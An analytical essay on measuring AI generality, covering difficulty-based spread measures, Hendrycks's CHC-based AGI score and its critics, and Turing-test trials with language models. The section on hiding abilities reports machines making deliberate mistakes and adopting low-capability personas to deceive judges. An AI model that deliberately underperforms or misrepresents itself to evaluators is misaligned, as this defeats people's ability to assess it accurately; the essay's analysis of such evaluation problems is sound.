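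Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that a weak system can be very general. They wanted a measure that could describe an assistant able to do only simple things, but a wide range of them, like the household assistant that scored at the 30th percentile on all ten tasks. This result is reasonable because generality isn't meant to measure achievement. A definition of AGI therefore needs a minimum capability as well as generality, and whoever writes the definition has to choose that minimum on other grounds, such as what skilled adults can do.

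Generality is the reciprocal of the spread, so it becomes infinite when the spread is zero, which is awkward in practice. It is also sensitive to small changes when the spread is low. If the spread falls from 0.2 to 0.1, generality rises from 5 to 10, although a few lucky guesses could account for the change. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting the spread itself beside the capability, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do in their graphs.

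### Dependence on the difficulty scale

All these calculations assume that the difficulty of each item is known. One of the experiments shows how much the results depend on how difficulty is measured. In it, 419 programs had tried to sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed the same answers with two difficulty scales. On one scale, a flower is hard if many of the ten flowers most like it belong to other species. On the other, it is hard if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it.

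| | Difficulty from similar flowers | Difficulty from decision steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean normalised generality | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with capability | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Most capable program | A neural network | A linear discriminant |
| Most general program | A decision tree with naive Bayes | A support vector machine |

Both scales are sensible, but the choice between them changes which program is the most general and even whether more capable programs are also more general. The negative correlation in the first column is the only clear sign of a trade-off among the 13 analyses, and it disappears in the second column.

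Two examiners who put the items in the same order can also reach different results, because spread depends on the distances between difficulties. Suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and half the items from there to 3, while another solves everything up to 7 and half the items from there to 9. Both have a spread of 1. Squaring every difficulty keeps the items in order but changes the spreads to 4 and 16, which makes the first system more general. Taking square roots instead changes them to about 0.37 and 0.18, which makes the second more general. Only a spread of zero stays the same under every change that preserves the order, because a system that solves every item up to some difficulty and none beyond it will still do so on the new scale.

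A low result can therefore mean that the system is uneven or that the difficulty scale is wrong. The rats' flat curves might mean that their memory is erratic, or that the number of earlier smells has little to do with how hard the task is for them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the average generality of a group as a sign of how much of its behaviour the scale explains.

Difficulties based on failure rates have the opposite problem: they tend to make every system look general. If an item counts as hard only because the participants fail it, their success rates will fall with difficulty partly because of how difficulty is defined. In some of the video-game analyses, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turned each game into a series of rising pass marks, so a program that cleared a high mark had necessarily cleared the lower ones. Mean generality was between 0.28 and 0.84 in the six analyses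 where difficulty came from the items, and between 0.73 and 0.91 in six of the seven where it came from results. The seventh, a chess tournament in Leiden, has a reported mean of 0.41, which looks like a copying error, since both its figures repeat the row for letter series and the article describes the tournament as more general than one with 0.73. The two groups of analyses also used different tasks, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

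### Items that are hard for people and easy for machines

Human failure rates are the obvious measure of difficulty for a definition of AGI, but machines often fail at things that people find easy. This mismatch, known as Moravec's paradox, is in effect a conflict between two difficulty scales. A humanoid robot that could do backflips but not open doors would resemble the third system in the tables, because it would succeed at tasks that are hard for people. If difficulty were based on how much computation each movement takes, the same robot might look quite general.

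Which scale to use depends on the question. If someone claims that a machine has the breadth of a person, its failures on things that people find easy are relevant, and the human scale shows them. An engineer who wants to predict the machine's next failure needs a scale based on what is difficult for the machine.

The highest levels of a human scale are also expensive to build. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest defining the levels so that one person in 10 can solve an item at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and so on. Confirming that an item belongs at level 5 would then take about 100,000 participants. They propose testing people on easier items and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. Either way, the choice of comparison group affects a system's measured generality as well as its measured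 performance.

Machine-based scales cost much less but go out of date. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates the difficulty of benchmark questions from the pattern of models' right and wrong answers, and warns that the difficulties could shift as models improve. An old model's calculated generality could then change even though its answers hadn't. Such scales are also easy to distort. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of one eccentric program to the group can make the other programs look like the eccentric ones.

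Both problems would go away if difficulty could be calculated from the tasks alone. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used Levin's Kt, a relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, and it predicted well which series people found hard. They hope a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. But nobody has shown how to calculate Kt for calming an angry customer or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a measure of generality for AGI would have to put such tasks on the same scale as letter series.

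### What the spread leaves out

Even with a perfect difficulty scale, the spread can't distinguish a specialist from an unreliable system. Suppose a test covers law, medicine, cooking and music equally at every difficulty. One system solves everything in law and medicine and nothing in the other two subjects, while another solves half the items in each subject at every difficulty. Their curves are identical, so each has a spread of 5 and a normalised generality of 0, although the first would be much more useful to a hospital.

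How tasks are counted also remains a problem within each level of difficulty. Adding another 50 easy cooking items will lower the first system's success rate on easy items and change its curve. Duplicating every easy item the same number of times would not change the curve, which is an improvement on the ordinary average.

More importantly, the measure covers only the tasks on the test. A person with a generality of +1 on the mazes is consistent at mazes, but may not be able to do many other kinds of task. By the same measure, a chess program that beat every opponent below its own strength and lost to all the others would be perfectly general among chess opponents. The spread is useful when the set of tasks is already broad, because it separates systems that fail only at hard tasks from those that also fail at easy ones.

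### Characteristic curves for language models

Evaluators of language models have used the curves more than the spread. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) scores each of 16,108 test items on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Written instructions describe the levels of each scale, from 0 for no demand to "5 or above". GPT-4o assigned the scores, which closely matched those of a five-person panel on a sample of items. Because the levels come from the instructions rather than from failure rates, they don't change when new models appear.

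Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and drew a curve for each model on each scale. To keep a hard demand of one kind from distorting the results for another, they counted an item at level 3 for science, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3. They define a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. If the test repeated its level-5 items 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the curve and the ability would stay the same.

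The curves differ in steepness as well as position. They are steep for attention, so a model's ability there predicts well which items it will pass. They are much flatter for knowledge of the social sciences, where models fail some fairly easy items and pass some hard ones. Steepness is closely related to spread, but the ability profiles that Zhou and colleagues publish record only the position of each curve. The researchers also fit a smooth curve to each set of results and pull it toward zero at the hard end, which could hide a model's failures on easy items. An evaluator could calculate the spread from the unsmoothed success rates without running new tests.

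Burden and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2021 measure, took a different approach when they advised the European Commission. The EU's AI Act places obligations on the developers of models that display "significant generality", so regulators need a way to identify these models. Burden and colleagues recommend measuring a model's ability in four cognitive domains, then either averaging the results or counting the domains in which it reaches a pass mark. The spread would be a poor substitute because a weak model that failed everything above the simplest items could count as more general than a powerful but uneven one.

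## Combining scores from different domains

Regulators who test a model in four domains can average its scores or count how many reach a pass mark, and the two methods can give different results. A model that scores 95, 95, 95 and 15 has the same average as one that scores 75 in every domain, but if the pass mark is 50, the first passes three domains and the second passes all four. The AGI score that Hendrycks's team published in October 2025 is an average, and critics have objected to both the averaging and the weights.

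### The score in *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks's team uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to turn its standard of a well-educated adult into tests. CHC theory is a psychological model that sorts human abilities into broad ones, such as reasoning, and narrow ones, such as induction. Psychologists built it from about a century of test results by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on, and most major IQ tests now follow it. The team adapted ten domains from the theory and weights them equally. A score of 100% means AGI.

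| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
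| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different totals. A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "well-educated" suggests. The team says it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so many people with degrees would probably fall short.

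These scores are out of date, since the definition's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5 and OpenAI has released several newer models. Other researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) uses GPT-5's results as its "frontier-model scores".

Hendrycks's team compares a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. The team also warns about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model may keep a huge amount of text in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently. But the total score counts a point for mathematics the same as a point for memory, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in the other.

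### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Compensability is the degree to which a combined score lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. An ordinary average is highly compensatory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and proposes a stricter score based on the generalised mean:

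M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, here on a scale from 0 to 1.
- p is the compensability exponent. The lower it is, the more the result depends on the weakest scores.

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. It doesn't work at p = 0, where the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, takes its place. A system that scores 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in another gets 0.5 at p = 1, 0.3 at p = 0 and 0.18 at p = −1, while a system that scores 0.5 in both domains gets 0.5 at all three values of p.

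Fourati doesn't settle on one value of p. The final score is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1, which is ½ ∫ M(p) dp between those limits. By this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, but the ten published scores average 57%, which makes the integrated score about 23%.)

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes a technical problem. One zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the formula for negative p would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any zero with a tiny number, one in a million, known as the floor. GPT-5's scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and the result depends on what replaces the sixth:

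| Floor | Geometric mean | Integrated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| One in a million | 15% | 23% |
| One in a billion | 8% | 22% |

The geometric mean of this profile therefore depends mostly on the floor, and a small enough floor would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati's formula describes scores as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of one millionth gives about 10%. The published figure of 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1.

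The integrated score is steadier and stays near 22% however small the floor gets, but that is because the negative values of p contribute almost nothing when the floor is tiny. Since those values make up half of the range, including them simply halves the score of any system with a zero.

Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, in which case its value should depend on the tests. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a million, so a floor of 0.01 would be easier to defend, and GPT-5 would then get 36%. Hendrycks's team awards whole points and describes current models' memory storage as "near 0%", so its data can't be used to determine whether GPT-5's true score there is zero or 1%. That difference would change the ordinary average by only a tenth of a percentage point.

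Larger improvements in the weakest domain also raise the integrated score much more than the ordinary average. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its integrated score would rise from 23% to about 54%. The larger rise may be reasonable if memory is what keeps the system from doing most jobs. But under the same rule, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth scores about 38%, less than a system that scores 40% in every domain, even though few employers would prefer the second system.

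The strict score also depends heavily on how the domains are divided. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory has a single broad ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories. If Hendrycks's team had kept storage and retrieval together and averaged GPT-5's two scores to 20%, its ordinary average over nine domains would be 61%. Its integrated score would more than double, from 23% to 54%, because the zero would be averaged into the combined domain.

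Dividing the domains more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the narrow abilities within each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the narrow abilities count equally. It falls this far because GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, an ability worth one point out of ten. Hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing, although GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic, but the calculation seems to me better evidence against using the geometric mean within domains.

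The hearing score of a person with full marks for everything except keeping a beat would fall from 90% to about 25%, which is too low for someone who is far from deaf.

Fourati argues for a strict rule mainly because abilities depend on each other. In people, for example, a limited working memory holds back reasoning. Machines can be different. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without being able to store new memories. Its poor memory doesn't stop it from solving a problem in a single session, but it could ruin a project that lasts weeks. Testing the system on long projects would show how much this weakness matters, which no method of averaging the ten scores can do.

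Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later set of Chollet's puzzles, and that these results are much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because a percentage score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. GPT-5.5 later scored 85% on the same set.

In a second trial, Fourati applied the measure to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro. That model averaged 72%, with an integrated score of 67%. GPT-5.1 averaged 58%, but its integrated score was only about 37%, largely because it scored 1.0% on a set of very hard contest problems and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens. Trouble with screens would hinder office work, but failing the contest problems doesn't show that a model lacks a basic ability, since hardly anyone can solve them. Penalizing low scores this heavily makes sense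 only if every benchmark tests something essential and the list is complete. Fourati accepts that no such score can measure progress toward AGI if the benchmarks leave out abilities such as long-term memory.

### Giving some domains more weight

Reynolds keeps the ten domains and the weighted average, but objects to weighting every domain equally. A zero for speed should lower the overall score less than a zero for memory storage, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. Reynolds sees intelligence as a cluster of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together, much as reproduction and shared ancestry keep the traits of a species together. The abilities that others depend on should therefore count for more.

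Reynolds calculates each domain's weight as:

w = λ × g + (1 − λ) × s

- g is how strongly the ability goes with general ability in people, as a share of the total for all ten domains.
- s is a judgement, also expressed as a share, of how much the other abilities depend on this one.
- λ is how far to trust the human data, and Reynolds suggests values from 0.6 to 0.9.

One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed. With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 64%.

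This works against Reynolds's own example, because memory storage now counts for less than it did under equal weights. A system with total amnesia and full marks elsewhere would score 93% instead of 90%. A likely reason is that the weights rely mainly on differences between people, which are weak evidence of how important an ability is when almost everyone has it, as with forming new memories. Reynolds acknowledges that the human data are correlational, and hopes to replace them with experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest. Until then, Reynolds recommends also publishing the equal-weight score and the range of results for different values of λ.

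The other objection is to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% for reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score is a poor measure of its ability. This objection applies least to the memory-storage domain, where some tasks already include questions about yesterday or last weekend. For the other domains, Reynolds proposes repeating the tests after delays, without outside aids or with unfamiliar material. Separate measures would record whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths, retains what it has learned, and corrects its mistakes.

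The measure of the pattern is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the average correlation between the original ten scores and the repeated ones. A serious gap in this measure is that if every score halved, the correlation would still be perfect and the system would get the maximum of 1. Readers would notice the decline only if evaluators also published the repeated scores.

### Adding physical ability

Hendrycks's team gives physical ability no weight, because it wants to assess the mind and not its motors and sensors. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, also start from CHC theory but give physical ability half of the total. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the same formula in LAPITHS, a framework for judging claims that AI systems think like people:

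Generality = ½ × (average of four cognitive domains) + ½ × (sensorimotor score)

The cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partly and 0 otherwise. Donvito and Lieto give large language models 1 in all four cognitive domains and 0 for sensorimotor ability, for a generality of 0.5, which is the highest score a system without a body can get. Centaur, a text-only language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, also gets 0 for vision, so its generality is 0.375.

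The cognitive marks are generous. Language models get full marks for reasoning, even though Donvito and Lieto cite a study in which GPT-4 solved fewer than 4 of 40 abstract puzzles, while the median person solved 15. Memory doesn't affect the generality score because the framework covers it under a separate heading. The 0.5 therefore depends mainly on which kinds of task a system can attempt, and little on how well it does them.

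Donvito and Lieto justify the large weight by citing research on embodied cognition, according to which human thought is rooted in perception and action. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that sensorimotor ability should count for as much as mathematics, reasoning, vision and language combined, because it concerns how people come to think. Donvito and Lieto also report an alternative that treats sensorimotor ability as one of five equal domains, which raises the language models' scores from 0.5 to 0.8.

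That change leaves the order of the systems they compared as it was, since all of them scored zero for physical ability. The order could easily change if one of the systems were a capable robot. Suppose a robot gets full marks for sensorimotor ability and half marks in each cognitive domain:

| System | Sensorimotor ability counts for half | Five equal domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.50 | 0.80 |
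| Hypothetical robot | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Adding physical ability to the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* can have a small or a large effect. The gentlest way is to add an eleventh equal domain. CHC theory itself covers more than that, including touch, smell and bodily movement. Jolakoski and colleagues count six broad abilities that Hendrycks's team omitted, and describe them as sensory, motor and domain-specific. The table assumes that a system without a body scores zero on everything added:

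| Scheme | Share of the total for the added abilities | Full marks in the original ten domains | GPT-5's 2025 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten domains | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| One physical domain added | 9% | 91% | 52% |
| All six omitted abilities added | 37.5% | 62.5% | 36% |
| Physical ability counts for half | 50% | 50% | 28.5% |

The third row is probably too harsh, because a system without a body might do well on any of the six that don't require one. The effect also depends on the rule for combining scores. Under Fourati's measure, with a floor of one in a million, a zero in a single physical domain would cut an otherwise perfect score to about 39%.

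### What the weights can change

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that proponents of a CHC-based definition can't change the theory's list of domains to suit themselves, but they can still choose the weights and the rule for combining scores. How much these choices matter depends on the claim being made.

GPT-5 does not meet the definition under any weighting that counts memory storage, where it scored zero. Hendrycks's team equates AGI with a score of 100%, and a weighted average reaches 100% only if every domain with any weight does. The same is true of Fourati's measure. No weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5 either, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains.

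The claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI is much less secure. If each domain's weight can range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's score can range from 43.5% to 70.5%. Weights would also affect whether a system counts as AGI if a company or regulator set the pass mark below 100%. With a pass mark of 90%, a system without a body could qualify if one physical domain were added, but not if two were, because its maximum score would then be 83%.

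## Using the Turing test as a test of generality

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The main argument for using it as a test of generality is that the judge can ask about any subject, including one the machine's developers never thought of, whereas an average of scores depends on a list of domains chosen in advance.

### The imitation game

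Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a party game. An interrogator communicates by teleprinter with a man and a woman in another room, so that their voices don't give them away, and has to work out which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In most later versions, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the machine passes if judges do no better than guessing, which would lead them to choose the machine as the human about half the time.

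Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not the standard for passing. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death used the forecast as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed.

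The game could serve as a test of breadth because questions and answers suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a chess move. The hidden player declines to write the sonnet, finds checkmate, and after half a minute gives the sum as 105,621, which is 100 too low. The interrogator can also follow up an answer, as examiners do in an oral exam to check whether a student has learned something "parrot fashion". If a machine writes a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, the interrogator can ask whether a winter's day would do as well.

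Turing expected one machine to cover so many fields because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. A new subject therefore requires only a new program. He thought that people who complained that machines' behavior lacked variety were really complaining about their small memories.

Turing kept bodies out of the game because he wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities, and didn't want to penalise a machine for being unable to "shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator therefore can't see, hear or touch the players, or ask for a practical demonstration. For example, the interrogator can ask how to untie a knot but can't hand over the rope. Stevan Harnad later proposed removing this restriction.

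### Trials with language models

The best-known modern trial is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). A fuller account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer version of the experiment. The judges in the first trial were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played four rounds as the judge and four as the human competing with the machine. The judge chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters, and then chose which one seemed human.

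The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Some models got a short prompt that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave background such as recent news. Others also got instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often, over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human.

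| Machine | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 with short prompt | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with short prompt | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o with short prompt | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they picked the real person it was up against. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't simply guessing.

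Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, which are closer to Turing's sums and chess problems. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned the writing style or the flow of the conversation.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that each lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%, and both language models still passed.

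Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They set no time limit and compared the model's results with those of the man-and-woman game, as Turing had described. Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games but identified the man and woman correctly in only 16 of 37, so the model failed badly by Turing's comparison. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed other researchers' tests.

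The evidence for that explanation is weak. The games with GPT-4-Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average, close to the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 passed, and game length had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. The model and its prompt seem more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and it was instructed to write formally while making frequent grammatical mistakes, an odd combination for a student. It also had to pose as a student at the judges' own university, where they could ask about local matters. Jones and Bergen's student judges, who shared a campus with the people they questioned, also did better than the online judges.

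A Finnish trial casts some doubt on the idea that a shared culture helps judges detect the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The model met the standard set in advance, though 36 games are too few to rule out that judges do somewhat better than chance.

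People still disagree about the results. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes people who deny that language models have passed the test from people who accept that they have but deny that passing shows intelligence. Whether passing shows generality is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on how judges use their time.

### How much of a machine's range a judge sees

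In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge sent about four to each player. Suppose a machine fails on a fifth of all subjects, and the judge picks a new subject at random for each message. With four messages, the judge will miss every weak subject in 41% of games, compared with 9% for 11 messages, which was typical of the 15-minute games.

Real judges don't pick subjects at random, and small talk about someone's job or weekend covers very little of what people can do. Most of these conversations wouldn't have revealed that a machine couldn't add, play chess or explain a contract. The chats were even shorter in the largest trial, an online game described in *Who are you?*. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes at a time, and they correctly identified bots in 60% of their games against them.

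A longer test gives a judge time to cover more subjects, but the judge may just make more small talk. In the 15-minute trial, Jones and Bergen found no relation between the number of messages in a game and the judge's accuracy. To measure breadth through conversation, testers have to get judges to ask about many subjects as well as give them time to do it.

### Hiding abilities in order to pass

A machine can also fail the test by being too capable. Turing saw that quick, accurate arithmetic would give a machine away, and replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. Jones and Bergen's judges gave reasons for their verdicts, and one of the most reliable was that the one they picked as human didn't know something an AI would know.

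Developers have therefore made their machines seem less able. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and patchy knowledge. In an earlier two-player trial, GPT-4's prompt included the line "You're pretty bad at math", as quoted by Temtsin and colleagues. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's trial called for very short replies and limited knowledge of the world.

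The results with and without the persona show that the score has little to do with breadth. GPT-4.5 could do the same range of things under either prompt, but the persona raised its score from 28% to 69% with student judges. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that could do little except turn a user's statements into questions. Because the test can't separate ELIZA from a model that could write programs and translate between dozens of languages, it does not work as a measure of generality.

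Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine has to seem more human than the real person in at least half its games. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of how well a machine imitates people, and they suggest reading it as a test of humanlikeness rather than intelligence. But it doesn't show that the test measures breadth. The persona also lets the machine choose whom it is compared with, and a machine posing as a teenager who is bad at mathematics isn't expected to know any tax law.

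Failing the test is weak evidence too. Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way very different from a person and so play the imitation game badly, but he argued that this objection wouldn't matter if some machine did play it well.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists another common complaint, that the test is all-or-nothing and so can't record gradual progress. The share of judges fooled can record progress, but only in persuasiveness. A separate imitation test for each ability would be more informative. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran more than 72,000 short tests on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words, estimating colours and detecting objects. Results for each task can show where a machine still differs from people, but not whether it is better or worse.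 A machine that named colours more accurately than anyone would be easy to tell from a person. Morris and colleagues consider the Turing test insufficient for measuring AGI.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His best-known example is a machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. A person can type only finitely many sensible things in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every possible conversation of that length, with a sensible reply at each point. Blockhead finds the conversation so far in this list and types the stored reply. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Grant (2022) concludes that passing is not sufficient for intelligence.

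The size of the list needed depends on the length of the test. Suppose a judge always has 1,000 sensible things to say next. A test in which the judge sends four messages then requires about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, stored replies, which would fit on a shelf of hard drives. At 27 messages, the list would need more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe. A long test therefore rules out a lookup table in practice, though a very short test might not.

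Block's logical point still holds, because he needed only the possibility of such a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people usually aim the example at the view that passing is logically sufficient for having a mind. Someone who treats a pass as evidence can accept Block's argument and keep using the test, just as a doctor can rely on a blood test that could conceivably be wrong. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even the logical point, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, not its inner process.

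The Blockhead objection matters less for generality than for intelligence. Under a capability definition, it makes no difference that Blockhead works by looking up its responses. A machine that could respond sensibly to anything a person might type for an hour would be very general over that range. Its ability would end abruptly after the hour, which is a good reason to test for longer.

Memorised answers are a more practical version of the problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about first love and the feeling of wind on the face, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this is why questions about human experiences were among the least useful to judges. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, though those judges may simply have been better at the game. Turing's follow-up questions also make it harder for a model to rely on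 memorised answers, since its training text is less likely to include a defence of the exact line it has just written.

### Longer tests with hostile judges

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet on a much more demanding version of the test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four participants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029.

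The rules leave the choice of judges to a committee. *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is stricter about who takes part. The judges and the people competing with the machine must all have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails, and they must try their best to expose the machine. The conversation has to last at least two hours.

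The pass mark is lenient by comparison. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the people. With five people in the test, the machine passes if at least half the judges don't rank it last, and a judge ranking at random would put it last only one time in six. The difficulty comes from the judges' skill and the time they have. In October 2025, forecasters on the site expected a machine to pass in May 2029. They put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 85% for the Kurzweil–Kapor version, the subject of *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

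These versions address much of the complaint about sampling. In two hours, an expert can ask about dozens of subjects and return to any answer that seemed weak, so they would probably catch a machine with a serious gap in its knowledge. Jones and Bergen recommend similar changes, including tests of an hour or more, experts in AI or psychology as judges, and payment for judges who answer correctly.

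But a longer and more hostile test makes it even more important for the machine to hide what it can do. Suppose an expert asks for a limerick in Finnish, a proof about prime numbers and advice on pruning roses, all within five minutes. A machine that does all three well shows a breadth that reveals it is a machine. To pass, it has to work out what one person could plausibly know and stay within that. A pass would then be good evidence that the machine has at least one person's conversational range, but a failure could mean either that its range was too narrow or that it showed too much of it.

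### The Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposes a version of the Turing test in which the judge is still free to choose what to test, but the machine no longer has to pass as human. He argues that developers want to build systems that do useful work, so a test should measure that instead of the ability to fool people. He notes that contestants for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, found it useful to fake typing errors.

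In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of remote work. The machine, or a skilled professional for comparison, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The job might be to train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune their systems to it as they can to a published benchmark.

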